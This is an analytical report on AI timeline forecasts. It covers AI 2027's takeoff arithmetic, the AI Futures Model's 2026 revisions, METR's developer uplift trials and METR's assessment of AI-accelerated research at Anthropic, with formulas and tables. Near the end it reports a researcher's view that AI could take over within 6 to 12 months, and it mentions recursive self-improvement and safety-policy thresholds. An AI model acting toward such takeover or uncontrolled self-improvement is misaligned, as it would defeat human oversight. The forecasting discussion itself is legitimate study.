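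For each step in AI progress, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need without AI, then divides that time by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up the research. Better AI raises the multiplier, which brings the next improvement sooner, and this feedback loop produces the forecast's intelligence explosion.

Take the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland think people alone would need about four years. A superhuman coder makes research on AI software 5 times as fast, and a superhuman AI researcher makes it 25 times as fast. Four years of research takes 9.6 months at the lower speed and 1.9 months at the higher one. If the multiplier rises by a constant percentage along the way, the whole step takes

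4 years × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(25/5) = 0.40 years

or just under five months. They also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so that the step takes no time. Including that chance brings the median down to about four months. The same calculation, with their numbers, gives the other steps:

| Step | Years without AI | Research multiplier | Time with AI | Median date reached |
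|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4 months | July 2027 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| To superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | April 2028 |

The final date is later than the separate times suggest because a long delay at any step pushes back every later step. FutureSearch's forecasters expected slower progress here too, with median estimates of about seven months for the first step and a year for the second.

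The 19 years in the second row reflect how the forecast accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the total research done so far gives the same proportional improvement. They suppose that automating the company's median researcher takes 10 years' worth of research and reaching the superhuman one takes another 5, which increases the total by half, from 10 to 15. The next step is twice as big, so the total must grow by half twice more, from 15 to about 34, which takes another 19 years' worth of research.

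That result is very sensitive to the guess of 5 years. If the earlier step takes 10 years instead, the total doubles from 10 to 20 years and must then double twice more, to 80. The next step then takes 60 years of human research instead of 19. With AI's help, it still takes only about 11 months, compared with 3.6 before. The forecast depends mostly on the multipliers, which have the least evidence behind them.

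### Would experiments hold everything up?

The usual objection is that researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need computing power. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* adds up the human-only times to well over a century and doubts that AI could compress them into a year. Amdahl's law is a rule from computer design. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

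1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes up half of AI research and becomes 100 times as fast. Research as a whole then goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. For a multiplier of 250, the parts that AI cannot speed up must have taken less than 0.4% of the time to begin with, or about a day and a half per year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this. They expected coding to become about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast. Even that estimate assumed that a company with unlimited coding labour would use its chips better. It could give all its computing power to the most promising project, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. It could also catch bugs before they ruined a run, stop failed runs early and learn more from small experiments. They multiplied their guesses for the gain from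 each of these to get 5.8, then lowered it to 5.

For the superhuman AI researcher, multiplying guesses in the same way suggested that progress would be 417 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and turned to surveys. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at the leading companies depends more on computing power. From this they estimated that researchers thinking 30 times as fast, with the same chips, would make progress 7 times as fast. They then allowed for more copies, better researchers and less variety among them, which raised the estimate to 26 times as fast.

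A second survey-based estimate gave 24, and Kokotajlo and Lifland took the agreement as a reason to settle on 25. But both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the company's best. This factor came from asking eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone matched the best researcher instead of the median one. Their median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a company starting from its real mix of staff would get half of that gain on a multiplicative scale, which is 2.5, the square root of 6.25. If the friends had answered differently, the two estimates would have moved together.

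Defenders of the forecast answer the Amdahl objection by noting that a superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, beat the best people at every part of research, including whichever part was the bottleneck. On this view, anyone who thinks AI will stay bad at some essential task should expect the milestone to come later, but need not dispute what happens after it. This answer covers missing skills but not delays from waiting for chips. After the milestone, the forecast depends on AI choosing experiments so well that it needs far fewer of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better at this than the top humans. They see no sharp drop in returns among the best human researchers and no reason to think people are near the limit, but nobody has data from above the human range.

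The forecast's uncertainty is much wider than the story's rapid pace suggests. The 80% range for the last human-only step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. So even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the forecast gives at least a 10% chance that superintelligence does not arrive this century.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate how much AI software improves for a given increase in research. They give a chance of about 60% that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into a much shorter time. That is still dramatic, but much milder than a century of human software research in 13 months, and the paper places the *AI 2027* forecast towards the aggressive end.

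When AI Futures Project replaced both models in December 2025, it lowered its own estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding is fully automated. That change is a large part of why its new date for full coding automation was three to five years later.

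## The AI Futures Model and its changing dates, December 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Model replaced both *AI 2027* models in December 2025. It simulates AI development from the present through the automated coder to superintelligence. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to November 2027.

### How the model works

The model follows one leading AI company. Its inputs are forecasts of how much computing power the company will have and how many people will work there, and the simulation then repeats a loop:

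1. AI agents do part of the coding. The model combines their work with that of human programmers to get the total coding labour.
2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. The lessons make its software more efficient. Better software and larger training runs raise effective compute, which makes AI more capable, and AI takes over more of the coding.

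Computing power limits how much the loop can speed up. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, uses a simplified version with somewhat different constants in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Suppose that AI helps a company as much as having all its staff work four times as fast. If computing power for experiments stays the same, research on algorithms goes

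4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

times as fast. Greenblatt credits algorithms with two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the rest, so overall progress goes

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.77

times as fast. To double the pace of progress, staff would have to work about 5 times as fast in Greenblatt's version and, by his reading, about 8 times as fast in the AI Futures Model.

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The December version bases this estimate on METR's time horizons. It assumes a horizon that an automated coder would need, extends the trend to that length, and converts the result into effective compute. For example, going from a three-hour horizon to a year of work (2,000 hours) takes 9.4 doublings, or about 37 months at four months each. The model treats this as 37 months of growth in effective compute at the present rate. The milestone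 arrives sooner if AI speeds up the research, or later if growth in the supply of chips slows.

Research taste matters most after the automated coder arrives, when the company has plenty of code but too few chips for all the experiments it could run. Lifland's central estimate was that the best researcher's taste is worth 3.7 times the median researcher's. He raised this to 4 in August 2026, and also raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, after seeing early results from P-Zero Research. The AI Futures Project reports that in these unpublished tests Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Another August change made the fastest intelligence explosions less likely: the simulated company must now train a new model before its AI benefits from a better algorithm.

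### Three to five years later

The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project attributes much of the delay to expecting AI to speed up progress less before that point. This assumption alone could account for up to three years of the delay, because 77 months of progress took only 40 calendar months in the April 2025 model and would have taken the full 77 without AI's help.

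One reader commented that the delay was so drastic that he trusted the group somewhat less, and he asked for smaller milestones that could be checked sooner. He also quoted one of the forecasters, who said that the model clashed with his own intuitions and that he was mostly going with the model.

The time-horizon anchor was the model's weakest part. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, while Lifland's estimate was 125 years. The difference is 5.4 doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. The forecasters also had to estimate how much easier each doubling is than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this one parameter, out of the model's 33, can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It proposes an eight-parameter model instead,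 and suggests that even rough estimates of how much AI helps people work would narrow the range of dates more than time horizons do.

In the comments on the December post, a physicist argued with Kokotajlo about whether the horizon must eventually become infinite. AI Futures Project defends the claim that it must with a toy model that plots the quality of a piece of work against the time spent on it. AI produces better work than a person in the first few minutes but improves more slowly after that, so the person eventually overtakes it. The time at which the two lines cross is the AI's time horizon. As AI gets better at long tasks, its line becomes steeper. Once it is as steep as the person's, the lines never cross and the horizon is infinite.

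The physicist replied that both lines must eventually flatten, and that a finite machine cannot have an infinite horizon. He expected steady doubling to continue, but thought that a horizon of about one month at an 80% success rate might already be enough for a superhuman coder. The horizon was three hours in April 2026, and if it doubles every four months, it will reach one month in spring 2028. That is close to the date Kokotajlo gave in April 2026, so rejecting acceleration does not by itself make the forecast later.

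### How each revision moved the dates

The table shows the authors' medians for the automated coder, with the 10th and 90th percentiles for August.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

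Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four reasons for the April revision. They switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

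Most of the change probably came from the shorter doubling time. At a constant rate, going from a three-hour horizon to a three-year one takes 11 doublings, which is 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year cuts only another six months. The authors' medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The August update added two more ways to set the anchor. One uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a rise of that size takes roughly a year. The forecaster guesses how much a leading company would be earning when it first has an automated coder, then finds the corresponding index score. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The update gave uplift the most weight because it is much clearer how much uplift an automated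 coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would have.

### Dating the automated coder from coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues explain the idea with a model that has only three parameters. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus one. If the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

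Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the automated coder requires an uplift of 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's numbers at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated coder |
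|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | 4.2 | 30 months | February 2029 |
| Automated coder needs 10x | 3.2 | 16 months | December 2027 |
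| Automated coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The requirement affects the date least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, delays the date by only four months. The present uplift matters far more, especially when it is small. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x moves the date by almost a year, though it would be hard to notice in an office.

Kokotajlo used the full model to get a date around December 2027, a few months earlier than with the simple one. In the full model, the gain doubles faster as the automated coder gets closer, because the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve and AI takes over the last human tasks quite quickly. Kokotajlo then moved the date one month earlier because events had been running at about 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, and that pace pointed to mid-2027.

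The other two authors moved further from the model's output. Lifland made his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, as he had in 2025, and for the chance that a shortage of training data would slow AI progress. The model's output for Halstead was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

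Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters without first working out what they implied. But he chose the numbers for all three, and each feeds into the same forecast of growing effective compute. AI Futures Project concedes that the authors may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing his uplift parameters. The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent with one another, which is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

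### How much faster does AI make programmers?

The oldest and best-controlled evidence on uplift is a randomised trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because they listed the tasks first, AI could not inflate the result by producing longer code or splitting work into smaller pieces.

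The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Becker and colleagues did not claim that the result applied to all programming. The projects had high standards and averaged over a million lines of code. The developers already knew them very well, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before.

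METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18% (the interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). The AI Futures Project's range of 1.04x to 1.2x comes from these figures.

METR thinks both results are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The time measurements were also unreliable because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Kokotajlo therefore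 treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible figure.

Surveys give much higher numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its technical staff put their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview at around four times what it would be without AI. This figure is a geometric mean, and the answers varied widely. A survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier, gave 1.25x. The gain over working without AI therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend in AI capabilities. Kokotajlo and his co-authors corrected for this by using the date when the trend would have reached a model that good, which gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

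The two surveys are not a good basis for a trend, because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second is an average over technical staff. Sixteen people answered a third survey, about Opus 4.6, which is quoted in a comment under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Their answers ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain, with a mean of 152%.

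The forecasters argue that staff probably exaggerate the gain, but that the doubling time is still right unless the exaggeration has grown. This holds if people overstate the gain by a constant proportion, but not if some of them gained nothing at the start. METR's developers believed they were saving 20% of their time, which is also an uplift of 1.25x, but they were actually slower. If Anthropic's staff were similarly mistaken in 2025, their true gain then was zero or negative, so it has no doubling time. Heavy users with a newer model were probably doing better than that, but nobody measured their gain.

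"Four times as productive" could also mean several things. Greenblatt distinguishes having everyone work four times as fast from having four times as many staff. Adding staff is much less useful because people get in one another's way and some tasks have to be done in sequence. The phrase could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but this measure exaggerates the benefit because people use AI for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. To try to avoid this problem, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created, as well as how much faster they worked.

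In spring 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI helped Anthropic about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering. If he came to believe the speed-up was truly fourfold, he would move his median forecast for the automated coder from about four years away to 1.3 years.

Estimates from records of actual work fall between the trial results and the highest claims. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven METR staff members finished the tasks they gave to Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it, and treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

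Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives an increase in research output of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

even if AI helps with nothing else. Allowing for AI to speed up routine code more than important code lowers this to between 2.3 and 2.7. If the new code is also 1.83 times as wordy as the old, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the result is close to 2. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and others at METR disagree. His figure is for research output, so it cannot go straight into the three-parameter model. The simplest version of his calculation implies that coding itself goes eight times as fast, which would bring the automated coder forward to March 2027.

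This evidence makes 2x a reasonable middle guess for August 2026 but does not rule out 1.5x or 3x. Between those two values, the forecast date for the automated coder ranges from December 2027 to October 2028.

### Good updating or an unstable method?

Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Kokotajlo meets this standard, since his dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The dates of a forecaster who always found reasons to keep AGI two years away, or who never admitted that it looked further off, would move more consistently in one direction.

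The causes of the revisions are less reassuring. The December delay came largely from a change in how the model treated AI's help with research, and AI was not slowing down at the time. The April revision had the best grounds, since new AI models had kept to the faster trend, but its decision to cut the required horizon to a third rested on impressions. The August revision changed the method again and fixed an approximation that had made the dates somewhat too early. Much of the movement therefore reflects what the forecasters learned about their own models.

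New evidence has not brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts closer together. Their medians for the automated coder were a little over two years apart at the start of 2026 and still were in August. Both expected a shorter wait by then, and Lifland's had gone from about one and a half times as long as Kokotajlo's to nearly three times as long. When a reader pointed out a similar pattern in their dates for top-expert-dominating AI, Lifland replied that a ratio exaggerates the practical difference, but he and his colleagues agreed that the lack of convergence was a concern. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and see the same data, so most of the gap comes from judgment.

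AI Futures Project told one reader that its uncertainty about when AGI will arrive should fall on average as evidence comes in, but could rise if AGI began to look further away. It explained that growth in chips and staff slows in later years, which spreads out the possible dates.

The ranges in these forecasts are a better guide than the medians. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070, and nothing in this record justifies a much narrower range. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* followed METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

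## The November 2026 measurement of faster AI research at Anthropic

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was still estimating AI's contribution to research from developer trials and staff surveys. On 5 November, METR published better evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to and how much of the change is due to AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most such information had previously come from the AI companies themselves.

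The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not try itself. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

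### A steeper line since October 2025

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

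A chart of public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, with the same rate before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out, and that adding them raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR says only that the newer models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

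In the spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Mythos Preview might be ahead because it was trained with an unusually large amount of compute. If so, progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. METR saw the compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The 95% interval around the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale is a bigger problem, because calculating the index requires an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is spread out. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the analyst assumed, a model that solves them should get fewer points, and recent progress looks slower. METR tried several assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration,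 to 2.9.

METR also fitted the trend to models from all developers and got only 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the opposite worry, that Anthropic optimises for the benchmarks in its own index. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger. If part of the 1.9 is Anthropic catching up, the 1.4 is a better guide to AI in general.

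### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but is substantially uncertain about this. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more of them with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

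AI still mostly helps people do research. METR reports that AI working on its own cannot yet produce major advances in the core of model training, though researchers told it they had seen "signs of life". *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its research and development tasks in September and found that Claude led 26% of them, up from none in February. People still supervised those tasks and gave high-level direction.

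The 80% is hard to combine with the 1.9 because the first describes the present and the second is an average over a year. In one of its calculations, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI made research progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. If the total pace was 1.9 in both months, other causes added 0.7 in May and only 0.2 in November, so they must have faded as AI's help grew. That may have happened, but the total pace could also be well above the yearly average by now, or AI's share could be smaller than METR thinks.

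### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

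METR published the AECI trend, so outsiders can argue about it, but they have to take METR's word for the 80% figure and for its finding that no obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year. This puts forecasters in a poor position, because the trend only describes the past year, and whether the speed-up continues depends on its cause and on the bottlenecks ahead.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR has earned some trust by keeping control of its conclusions and by criticising the redactions, even though it noted that it could lose access to companies in future as a result. But midway through, Anthropic dropped an agreed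 check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Through its access, METR had already found one difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

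The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold is debatable because METR's baseline is an average that includes Anthropic's slow stretch, and the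 fastest sustained rate was presumably higher.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates the size of the researchers' speedup.

She begins with effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, its growth is the growth in training compute plus the gains from better algorithms. Suppose algorithms account for a share s of the growth, and training compute keeps growing as before. For the total to grow twice as fast, algorithms must improve

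m = 1 + 1/s

times as fast. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, m is 2.5, and if they account for half, it is 3. Cotra arrives at the same range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes labour, but it also takes computing power for experiments. Cotra combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on two inputs:

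research output = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. Cotra treats labour and chips as similarly important, so a is one half. With the same chips, four times the labour then gives only twice the output. To go 2 to 3 times as fast, a company needs 4 to 9 times the labour, which is the square of the speedup.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. At the old pace, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this. Hiring cannot suddenly go much faster, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. If, after some months, improvements are 25% harder to find than they would have been on the old path, labour must rise by a further factor of 1.25², or about 1.6. This raises the required increase in labour from 4 to 9 times to 6 to 14 times. Cotra's own guess is about 10, with a lot of uncertainty either way.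 Like Greenblatt, she means everyone working ten times as fast, which is worth far more than ten times the staff.

The result depends most on the assumption that labour and experiment compute count equally. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, equal weights require an uplift of about 6. A labour exponent of 0.7 lowers the required uplift to under 4, and an exponent of 0.3 raises it to 21. The formula also allows labour to replace chips without limit. If experiments are a hard bottleneck, no amount of labour could double progress, and a measured doubling would mean that something other than labour had contributed. For the same doubling, Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, estimated an uplift of about 5, and he read the AI Futures Model as implying about 8. Both figures are inside Cotra's range of 4 to 9, but they come from similar formulas.

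The starting figure matters nearly as much. The table below assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms account for half to two-thirds of ordinary progress. It uses equal weights and leaves out the extra labour needed once researchers have used up the easy ideas.

| Pace of progress, compared with before | Pace with AI's part alone | How much faster algorithms improve | Labour uplift needed |
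|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (METR's low figure) | 1.24x | 1.4–1.5x | 1.8–2.2x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.32x | 1.5–1.6x | 2.2–2.7x |
| 1.9x (main AECI estimate) | 1.72x | 2.1–2.4x | 4.3–6x |
| 3x (METR's high figure) | 2.6x | 3.4–4.2x | 12–18x |

Cotra notes that her 10x agrees surprisingly well with Anthropic staff's reports that the best internal model makes them about 12 times as fast. But the 12x comes from informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a more formal Anthropic survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and framing, and partly because people answer such questions badly.

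The October figure also fits poorly with an estimate for the spring. In July, Kwa estimated from how much code Anthropic merged between April and June that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. If the uplift was 2.5x in the spring and 10x by October, the gain over working without AI rose from 1.5 to 9 in roughly five months, doubling about every two months. In August, Kokotajlo had assumed that the gain in coding doubled every five months. The spring estimate may be too low because Kwa counted only help with coding, but an overestimate in October would also explain the mismatch.

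### New dates from the AI Futures Project

Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers further, which would produce better AI sooner. If this compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. Her own conversion gives a reason to doubt this, because AI's help must grow quickly just to keep progress at double the old pace, and faster still to accelerate it.

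On 10 November Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward, with METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. They estimated the speed-up due to AI at 1.7x, in line with the 1.72x in the table above. Their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. The estimated speed-up is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

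In August, Kokotajlo's model had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They used six methods, most of them simple extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main input |
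|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Self-reports by Anthropic staff |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's review of its own tasks |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The recent speed-up, plus staff self-reports for the later date |
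| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | An assumption that better software alone can sustain an explosion |
| Keep only those runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate of AI's speed-up |

The agreement among the six rows is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be, because at least three of them rely on METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up. If the true AI-driven speed-up is 1.3x, the dates in those rows all move later. The staff reports and the task review are separate data, but both are Anthropic's descriptions of itself.

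The automation figures also allow for a later date than "late 2027". The share of tasks led by Claude rose from zero to 26% between February and September, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100% in spring 2028. The share would reach 100% sooner if its growth accelerated, which may well happen, because new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

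To get the February date, the forecasters ran the August model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs in which AI's speed-up matched METR's estimate for November. In the median run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later, because this meant the speed-up had been growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had first kept.

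It is risky to forecast from the few runs of a model that survive a result the model thought very unlikely. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong with it and reached no strong conclusions. Filtering on 1.7x also takes the estimate at face value. Suppose someone gives a speed-up that large a 4% chance beforehand, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After reading METR's assessment, they should put the chance at

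0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

Anyone who trusted the August model less would reach a higher estimate, which seems reasonable given how often these models have needed correction. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions.

### Who changed their minds, and who didn't

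Several well-known people shortened their forecasts within two weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that he wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x with Claude Opus 5.5.

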